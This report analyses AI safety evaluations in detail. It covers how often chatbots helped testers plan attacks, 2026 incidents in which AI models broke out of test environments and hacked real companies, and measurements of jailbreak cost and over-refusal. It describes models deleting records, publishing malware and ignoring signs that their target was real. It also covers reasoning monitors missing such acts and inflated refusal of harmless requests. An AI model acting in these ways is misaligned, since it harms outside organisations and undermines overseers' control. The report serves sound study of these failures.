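### How 322 acceptable answers can yield a plan

OpenAI wrote to GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that all but three met its current policy, according to Brinsa. GAO nevertheless got what it considered a viable plan from ChatGPT.

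The number of responses is part of the explanation. Three failures in 325 responses is a rate of 0.92%. If each response independently had that chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would grow quickly with the length of the conversation.

| Answers in the conversation | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 37% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 325 | 95% |

Three failures are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.2% to 2.7%, which would put the chance of at least one failure in a 50-answer conversation between roughly 10% and 75%.

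Answers in a conversation aren't independent, either, because the tester learns from every refusal. Failures therefore probably cluster after the tester has found an approach that works. If the 325 answers were divided into stretches of 50 and all three failures fell in the same one, only about 15% of the stretches would contain a failure, instead of 37%, but that stretch would contain everything the tester needed. The simple formula may therefore overestimate how many conversations contain a failure and underestimate how serious the failure is in those that do.

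Refusals also improve the score. Walsh said that one company had sorted more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third got benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections towards something less harmful. The company was probably OpenAI, given the similar total. If so, its three failures were nearly 3% of the roughly 108 responses that were neither refusals nor redirections.

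The percentage of acceptable responses can make a chatbot look almost successful even when a user has obtained a prohibited answer. If one user gets the answer on the 11th try and another gets the same answer from a second chatbot on the 325th, the failure rates are 9% and 0.3%, but both users now have the answer. The second chatbot's greater resistance still has some value because many people would have given up before the 325th try.

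A plan can also consist mostly of answers that are acceptable on their own. Suppose nine of a plan's ten parts are ordinary facts of the kind found in a street map or an events calendar. A reviewer who grades each response separately would pass those nine and fail the tenth. If the user found the tenth part in a library instead, the reviewer would pass every response, although the chatbot had supplied most of the plan. Judging single answers more accurately would not catch this. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar weakness in the Raine case, where it scored a photograph without the months of messages that made it alarming.

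Because an attacker has a goal, it makes sense to count whole attempts and the time each one took. By that count, GAO succeeded in all four of its attempts. If each attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was probably above 47%, because a lower one would produce four successes less than 5% of the time. For any single platform, one success in one attempt only makes a chance below 5% unlikely. The audit is therefore decent evidence that leading chatbots in general were not hard to get past in spring 2026, but very weak evidence of how any one of them compared with the rest.

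CNN's results would also depend on whether they were counted by question or by scenario. A chatbot that helped with 40% of questions would be among the better performers. But if each scenario contained one question about places and one about weapons, and the answers were independent, it would have given some help in 64% of scenarios.

### The cost of watching whole conversations

Developers could respond by judging whole conversations, but this creates new mistakes. A novelist who has discussed a fictional bombing may later ask for a map for a holiday. If the chatbot treats the earlier discussion as a sign of danger, it will refuse a harmless request it would have answered in a new conversation.

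The consequences are greater when a company acts against the user. In GAO's tests, one company suspended the undercover account, only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. A company that acts after its chatbot has helped with a plan can stop further help, but the user can keep what the chatbot has already written.

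A company could still prevent an attack by telling the police. The Center's summary describes a case in which OpenAI staff flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada for possible violence and banned the account, but did not alert law enforcement. Months later, the user allegedly carried out the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge.

The decision looks like a terrible mistake in hindsight, but a company can't simply report everyone its software flags. For example, if 100 of a service's 100 million users were planning an attack, software that flagged 90% of them and one in 10,000 of the other users would flag 90 planners and about 10,000 people who weren't planning one. Human reviewers would have to find the 90, and they may have little to go on besides the conversations.

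### The missing comparison with a search engine

In its summary of the audit, GAO acknowledges that the information in the plans "wasn't new". It argues that the danger is speed, because the platforms combined the information into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

This claim about capability gain is plausible, because finding scattered facts, discarding the wrong ones and fitting the rest together takes effort, and chatbots are good at such work. But GAO timed only the attempts with chatbots. It had no comparison group trying to produce the same plans with an ordinary search engine, so the audit can't show how much time the chatbots saved.

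An experiment could measure how much a chatbot adds to a search engine. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to use a search engine alone or with a chatbot, give everyone 12 hours, and have experts grade the plans without knowing who had used a chatbot. If 18 of 20 people with chatbots succeeded, the chatbot would have added almost nothing if 17 of 20 without one also succeeded, but a great deal if only 4 did. GAO's four successes are consistent with either result, so they don't show how much the chatbots helped.

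Asking volunteers to plan bombings would be dangerous, so researchers would need a harmless task that requires similar research and planning. They should also record how long each person took. A chatbot that cut the work from three weeks to one day could matter even if everyone with a search engine eventually succeeded, because during those three weeks some would-be attackers would lose interest and others might be caught.

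ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, and that users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with the help of Anthropic's model. The shootings show that some attackers turn to chatbots, but not whether the attackers learned anything they couldn't have found elsewhere.

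The comparison with web search matters less for the CNN investigation. Much of what the chatbots told the supposed teenagers was probably easy to find, and Perplexity is built around web search. But a 13-year-old who hints at a school shooting and gets cheerful advice also misses a chance to hear an objection. Claude's helpline suggestions might do some good even if the teenager could find the same facts in a minute, though nobody has measured how often such suggestions help.

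### Whether the persistence was fair

A test that stops at the first refusal mainly measures how a chatbot handles idle curiosity, because someone intent on mass murder is unlikely to give up after one refusal. Companies can rightly object that a tester who spends hours getting round refusals is not a normal user, but the same is true of someone planning such an attack.

GAO's investigators used consumer accounts that anyone could open, and the techniques that worked were common. The companies did not know about the tests, so they could not prepare for them or treat the accounts more strictly. Covert accounts that resemble real customers' accounts also reduce the risk that a model will behave better because it detects a test.

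The investigators posed as people with little knowledge of AI, but they were professionals who had selected prompts from research, could consult experts, and could work for hours without fearing arrest. GAO warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. A nervous beginner might take much longer than 12 hours or give up, but a determined attacker could continue past 24 hours, when GAO had planned to stop.

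### The replies from companies and Congress

Anthropic told GAO it does not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. According to Mascaro, Anthropic took the finding seriously but said it could not verify it. FedScoop reports that Anthropic also objected to the comparison between models. That objection is right, because GAO tried each platform only once and gave only half of them the same scenario. Anthropic added that it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. Those layers did not stop the plan in GAO's test, whichever of the four plans it was.

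All four companies said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with every release, and OpenAI acknowledged that work remains.

The chatbots probably changed after GAO tested them, but AI companies replace their models so often that this would have happened without an audit. Newer safeguards may not address these attacks. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, might not catch a question about when a building is crowded. GAO could find out whether the current products do better by repeating its four tests, ideally several times on each platform.

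The investigations also put different amounts of pressure on the companies. CNN and the Center named every chatbot, so a parent or a business customer could compare Perplexity's 100% assistance rate with Claude's refusals. GAO named the four platforms but did not say which plan each had produced, partly to prevent misuse of its findings. A ranking would also have been misleading, because GAO ran only one test per platform. But withholding this detail put less pressure on each company, since readers could not tell which one had produced which plan. GAO had written in an earlier paper that developers' incentives mainly favour improving performance over addressing security problems such as malicious use.

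The audit quickly led to a plan for hearings in Congress. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who had requested the audit, is due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027, and she said one of her first hearings would cover AI risks and ways to improve safety. She also said that, without action from Congress, it was a question of "when — not if" someone would use AI to carry out a major attack. The audit supports her concern that chatbots will help plan an attack, but it contains no estimate of how likely an attack is or how much AI raises the risk.

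Republicans had taken up the subject earlier. In November 2025 the House passed a bill from August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, that would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess terrorist groups' use of generative AI every year. Pfluger then asked GAO to review how malicious actors use AI and how agencies respond. The Senate had still not voted on the bill when MeriTalk reported his request. Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026) dates his letter to 17 March, six days after CNN's story, though his bill predated the story. GAO accepted the request but said the work would have to wait until staff finished other reviews.

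## Models that broke into real companies' systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, several developers reported that AI models had broken into the computer systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Nobody had tried to produce these failures, whereas GAO's investigators had to work for hours to get chatbots to help plan an attack.

OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July. Its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident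 on 9 September.

Meta and Google confirmed similar events. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### What the Claude models did

All four Claude incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Irregular, an outside company, had built the exercises. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

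The models ran without the safety classifiers that Anthropic adds to its public products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. The models still had their usual safety training.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |
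| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
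| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped |

Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dropped the concern, partly because it took the computers' date, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment.

The three incidents from July involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic searched. That rate is a poor guide to how often Claude would attack a real system if it had the chance, since many of the other runs may have had no open connection. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides a more useful figure. It deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise, and in 9 of 43 runs (21%) the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations,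 according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). All 43 runs repeated a single exercise, and other exercises might give a very different rate.

### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions). The models had been misinformed about their surroundings, and the company thought they had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) called the behaviour misaligned and identified two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

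The first judgement had relied on the models' written reasoning. Anthropic later admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own account of them. Bing Chat's explanations of its own mistakes were weak evidence for the same reason.

For the second judgement, researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded runs, edited the evidence they saw and checked whether their actions changed. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it took its surroundings for a simulation, clearer signs of reality should have made it hold back. These signs made it more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results without the run's history were much more likely to recognise them as coming from a real system. This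 suggests that the evidence was clear enough, but something about being deep in the task led the model to misread it.

The same method undercut the most reassuring part of the July report, that the newest of the three models stopped once it identified its target as real. When researchers reran that model from points in its transcript, it usually continued the attack. A single run, good or bad, shows little about how a model usually behaves. Opus 4.7 responded better to editing, and attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

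Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

Outsiders criticised Anthropic for conflicting reasons. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, saw the incidents mainly as a failure to contain the models. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, an analyst joked that Anthropic was boasting of having beaten OpenAI by three break-ins to one. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, thought Anthropic had played the problem down, and objected to its letter telling Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic later walked the letter back and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have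 been handled better.

McKerchar is right that containment would have prevented these incidents, and Anthropic agrees. But the open connection doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognised as real. Calvin's complaint is therefore stronger, and Anthropic's own September findings support it.

### Why a test of refusals would have missed this

Refusal tests use forbidden requests, but Anthropic's request was legitimate. The company asked the models to attack a fictional machine, and they were right to agree. They failed later, in runs that lasted between 10 and 34 hours, by choosing a target that nobody had asked them to attack. A model could refuse all 2,006 single prompts in Cisco's test and still choose the wrong target during a long run.

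Training the models to refuse more requests would not have solved the problem either. A model that refused every hacking exercise would have attacked nobody, but Anthropic could not have measured how dangerous its skills were, and security staff could not have used it to test their defences. A well-behaved model would have accepted the exercise and stayed within its limits.

Anthropic found that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents, but also much of the exercise. Organisations with access to Mythos 5 use it without these classifiers, so the model's own judgement matters more.

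Anthropic wrote the test prompts itself, so it could not blame its users the way X blamed its own for Grok's images. The companies whose systems Claude broke into had never asked Claude for anything.

The exercises were still unusual, because the models had been told to attack something, had false information about the internet and, in several cases, couldn't reach their target. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But the underlying faults also appear outside hacking. In a business simulation, Fable 5 rationalised fixing prices after describing the practice as unethical. An agent that spends hours on an office task may also get round an obstacle in a way its user would never have approved.

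Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic found suspicious records on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, a week before the public heard about the records. It stopped the tests in response to this technical finding, although publicity around OpenAI's case had prompted the search that uncovered the records.

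*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic then changed the way it tests and trains models. A new classifier monitors test runs live. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to more secure environments. It asked outside testers to follow new rules that call for checking that the environment is sealed and that the exercise has a solution, since a model that can't reach its target often looks elsewhere.

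Prompts should now state which systems a model may attack and phrase boundaries as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas the claim "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and the model then has to work out what else in the prompt might be wrong.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. It suspected that models had learned to cheat from training tasks where they could score well without doing the work properly. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that were vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, and it behaved worse than any of the public models they tested. This shows that such training can cause similar behaviour, but Anthropic found no single root cause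 for the real incidents.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would harm a real company. It could also understate this if they would have called a real company's systems a simulation too.

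Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a separate monitor that reviews models' reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning that nothing was real led the monitor to the same conclusion.

### What a claim of low risk depends on

Two weeks after the first disclosure, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the dangers its models posed. The report raised the rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes. Such a rating covers everything a model might do, so no list of refused prompts could establish it. The report instead sets out a chain of claims, mainly that the models probably lack strong abilities they are hiding, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would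 probably limit the harm if it occurred.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training.

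An invented example shows why the reason matters. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it would try if it could, and a 50% chance that safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.1%

Weak capabilities are reassuring only until models improve. If a more capable successor raises the first figure to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 2.5%, which is 25 times as high.

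Jurkovic and colleagues also called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If a method gives a result of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high, a "low" result multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only about 1.2. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

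The review was limited because it was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though the company removed nothing. Even with better access, researchers would have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that good scores on alignment tests may just mean that training has taught a model to do well on those tests.

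In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time from AI that automates AI research. But METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

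### Whether publicity discourages disclosure

The disclosures also drew regulators' attention. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent both companies subpoenas of more than 50 pages each on 14 October. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, and it planned to make executives testify. The FTC confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News and said they concerned possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

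A developer could conclude from this that keeping quiet is safer. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed the break-ins, so the public might never have heard about the break-ins if Anthropic had not disclosed them. If companies that search their records and publish the results get subpoenas, others have a reason not to search.

Events in 2026 mostly point the other way. OpenAI's disclosure led directly to Anthropic's. After the bad press, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records, reported the fourth incident, published the Mythos 5 transcript and replaced its July judgement with a harsher one. Staying silent was also risky, since the FTC's investigation came amid scrutiny of incidents that companies had not previously disclosed, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). A subpoena can also force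 a company to hand over records it never meant to publish.

Most of these disclosures came before the FTC's demands, so they can't show how developers will behave now. And a company that hid an incident would leave little for outsiders to find. The clearest known case of withholding is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help competitors develop AI faster.

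## Measurements of refusal across many models

Researchers who run the same tests on many models avoid much of the selection bias in which failures become public. They can also measure what a single failure doesn't show, such as how much work an attack takes and how many harmless requests the same model refuses.

### How long it takes to break a model

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been testing leading models since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had attacked. Recording only whether each system could be broken would therefore not have distinguished one developer from another.

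AISI also records how long its experts take to find a jailbreak that works almost as well as removing the safeguards. For requests about biological weapons, they took 10 minutes on one leading system and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months later. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well once found, so an attack success rate would not have shown the improvement.

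The extra hours matter because most people give up. Suppose 100 people are trying to misuse a model, and half of those still trying give up every hour. If finding a jailbreak takes 10 minutes, 89 of them will find one. If it takes seven hours, probably only one will, and the company will have had seven hours to notice the attempts and ban the account.

Expert time measures how hard a jailbreak is to find. Once someone shares it, the next person may need only minutes to use it. This partly explains the 40-fold gap. AISI broke the earlier system in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public, so that figure excludes the time someone else spent discovering it. For the later system, the testers had to develop a new attack themselves.

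In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AISI team's work, Davies (2025) calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". Testers also get better with practice, so if they were more skilled when they attacked the later system, the 7 hours understate how much its safeguards had improved.

The times vary just as much between companies and between subjects.

| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break |
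|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biology | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful subjects and biology | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

The last row helps explain why public evidence about jailbreaks often seems contradictory. A company can truthfully report that its model is hard to jailbreak on biology, and a user can post an abusive answer from the same model the same day. Davies points out that the company may have put most of its effort into blocking a narrow set of dangerous requests.

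AISI found that more capable models were only slightly better at resisting attacks in a public competition. It compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted the attacks. The R² was 0.097, meaning that test scores explained less than a tenth of the variation in resistance, and the correlation was about 0.31.

AISI thinks the main cause is how much effort a company puts into its defences. The difference between subjects supports this, because a model's intelligence doesn't change when someone asks it about a subject other than biology.

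Newer results show that strong safeguards still fail against skilled testers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before the July launch, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. Unlike real attackers, AISI's testers could read the exact policy and the safety monitor's reasoning, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

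Expert hours may soon be a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software searches for the jailbreaks, attackers mainly need computing power, and *Risk Under Pressure* proposes measuring their effort by how much they use. It found that safety training made attacks require more computing power overall but left some kinds of harm much easier to elicit than others.

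### The price of a jailbreak

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimates the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given subject. The estimate assumes that the attacker uses a toolkit that automatically combines known elements of jailbreaks into new attacks. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models, covering chemical, biological and cyber attacks among other dangers.

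| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects, $24 for cybersecurity alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 if one exists |

A price of this kind depends on both the cost of each attempt and its chance of success. If trying one candidate attack costs c dollars and a share q of candidates work, an attacker spends c/q dollars on average to find one that works. For example, if each candidate costs 50 cents to try and the average cost of finding a working attack is $58, one candidate in 116 works.

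When no candidate attack works, a tester can only give a lower limit on the average cost of finding one that does. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a tester who spends S dollars without success can say with 95% confidence that the average cost is above S/3. Ruling out an average below $14,000 would therefore take about $42,000 of unsuccessful testing. The limit would still apply only to the kinds of attack the toolkit can produce.

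The results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on the attacker. AISI broke its cybersecurity safeguards in every round, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the same month. AISI had inside information and experts who could adapt, and OpenAI had patched AISI's jailbreaks by the launch. FAR.AI's prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

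Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's protection probably came from outside the model. In a later comparison, OpenAI reported that the model had resisted only 5.8% of a fixed set of jailbreaks for high-risk biology requests, while the next model, GPT-6 Astra, resisted 97.3%. OpenAI had run its earlier jailbreak tests on GPT-5.6 without the public product's full safeguards, and these figures most likely come from the same kind of test. If so, the product's classifiers stopped most of what GPT-5.6 Sol itself would have answered, and an attacker who got past them would now also have to overcome GPT-6 Astra's own strong resistance.

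FAR.AI argues that the weakest model matters most, because an attacker can try another chatbot if one refuses. This is true if the weakest model is capable enough to help, but FAR.AI's prices do not measure how much a model helps an attacker.

FAR.AI also found that every weakness belonged to a known type of attack that other developers already defend against. This agrees with AISI's view that developers' effort explains most of the differences. A jailbreak that takes little effort is therefore stronger evidence of neglect than one that took a team of experts seven hours, although both could appear in a headline as a broken model.

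### Harmless requests that sound harmful

A model that refuses everything would be impossible to jailbreak, so a test of jailbreak resistance needs a test of over-refusal too. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful questions for contrast. One of the harmless questions is how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A model that refuses to answer it is probably reacting to the word "kill".

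Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and partly refused another 22%. GPT-4 refused about 6%. Without Meta's standard system prompt, Llama 2 refused only 14% outright, so the prompt accounted for more than half of its outright refusals. This suggests that Meta could have removed many of the mistakes without retraining the model, though removing the prompt might also have made some harmful answers more likely.

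Models soon did well enough on XSTest that researchers wanted harder questions. OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues published in 2024, used language models to rewrite harmful requests as about 80,000 harmless ones that still sound suspicious. It also includes 600 harmful requests, to catch models that do well by answering everything. Across the models tested, the correlation between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones was nearly 0.9, so most developers had apparently made their models safer by making them over-refuse.

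On a harder subset of about 1,000 questions, Claude 3 Opus refused about nine in ten, while GPT-4o refused fewer than one in ten. But Cui and colleagues had picked these questions because several large models refused them, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users were refused. The researchers had also used other language models to decide which requests were harmless, and some refusals of borderline requests may have been reasonable.

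OpenAI's biology tests show that the trade-off is not fixed. They measure the model alone, without its classifiers.

| Model | Safe responses to the most serious requests | Harmless requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused twice as many harmless requests. GPT-5.5 was almost as safe as GPT-5.4 and refused nearly three quarters fewer harmless requests. Better training can therefore sometimes make a model both safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

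Users may still be refused more often than these figures indicate, because the classifiers also block requests. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledged that this could inconvenience harmless users. It let people retry a blocked request on a less capable model, much as Anthropic does with Fable 5.

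OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better than its predecessor both at handling harmful requests safely and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. That may be true on average, but in biology, wrongful refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2% in OpenAI's own test. SecureBio, an outside group that tested the models with their safeguards on, found a larger increase. Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%.

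### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Whether Astra's change is an improvement depends on how much weight harmful answers get relative to needless refusals. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis weighs the two in its Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses with the percentage of harmless ones it answers, and gives the first more weight because the harms are so serious.

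The index uses five tests. Four of them, FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA, are versions of public tests. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether a model keeps refusing when a user tries common jailbreaks.

If refusals counted for two thirds of a score and harmless answers for one third, GPT-5.6 Sol would get 77.1 and Astra 87.0, based on SecureBio's figures. Astra would score higher under any weighting that gave refusals more than 18% of the total.

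Such a score can also mislead. Under the same invented weighting, a model that refused every request would get 66.7, though almost nobody would want to use it. A dangerous model that answered every harmless request and refused only half the harmful ones would get the same score.

A weighted score also doesn't reflect how rare harmful requests are. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra would, at SecureBio's rates, block about 220 more harmless requests for each additional harmful request blocked. That might be worth it for requests about engineering a virus but not for requests about rude jokes. Artificial Analysis avoids part of the problem by covering only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use.

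The index tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs models with downloadable weights locally and without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to measure what a determined attacker could get. The results are less useful to a business that plans to run a downloadable model behind a good filter, because they will make that product look less safe than it is.

Artificial Analysis drew up a broader list of risks with Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies, but postponed many of them to later versions of its index. The current version covers offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation, deception, sycophancy, privacy, nonconsensual sexual images, and harmful actions by AI agents.

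Most of the embarrassing or harmful behaviour that became public between 2023 and 2026 falls into the second group. A model could get the highest score on the index and still flatter a user with delusions, undress a stranger in a photograph or draw a Black Nazi soldier. Refusal scores may improve while other behaviour gets worse. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did, although it was much better at refusing harmful requests.

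### Refusals over time

A company can change a model without changing its name, so someone who tested it in March may get different answers in June. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same 100 sensitive questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that the share it answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. For the older GPT-3.5, the share rose from 2% to 8%.

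GPT-4's refusals also became much shorter, and the success rate of a known jailbreak fell from 78% of the questions in March to 31% in June. OpenAI had apparently made the model more cautious and harder to trick, but less likely to explain its refusals. The rise for GPT-3.5 was only six questions, so it is weaker evidence of a deliberate change.

Two measurements three months apart can't show when GPT-4 changed or why. The June version came out four months after Bing Chat's conversations with journalists, but by then millions of people had used GPT-4 and given OpenAI many other reasons to adjust it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had no access to OpenAI's decisions and did not test whether publicity had influenced the company.

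SpeechMap, which a pseudonymous developer launched in April 2025, tracks how models respond to requests for controversial content, such as political arguments or criticism of governments. Other AI models sort the responses into answers, evasions and refusals. At launch, its results suggested that OpenAI's models had become less likely to answer political questions over time, though the then-new GPT-4.1 was slightly more likely to answer them. Grok 3 answered 96.2% of the requests, compared with an average of 71.3% across models.

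SpeechMap's figures measure how often models answer, but answering is not always right, and the AI judges may be biased. Still, regular tests with the same questions can reveal a change that the company has not announced, and they make it harder to mistake one strange refusal for a new policy.

OpenAI can measure changes using real ChatGPT conversations, which outsiders can't do. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took a sample of conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model rewrite the last reply in each. Software then labelled the replies that broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI predicted that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that unacceptable responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Because the conversations came from ordinary users, these figures are a much better guide to everyday failure rates than results from a collection of difficult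 prompts.

The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and OpenAI warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare failures. OpenAI also accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category, so comparing ten unchanged categories would produce one false alarm on average.

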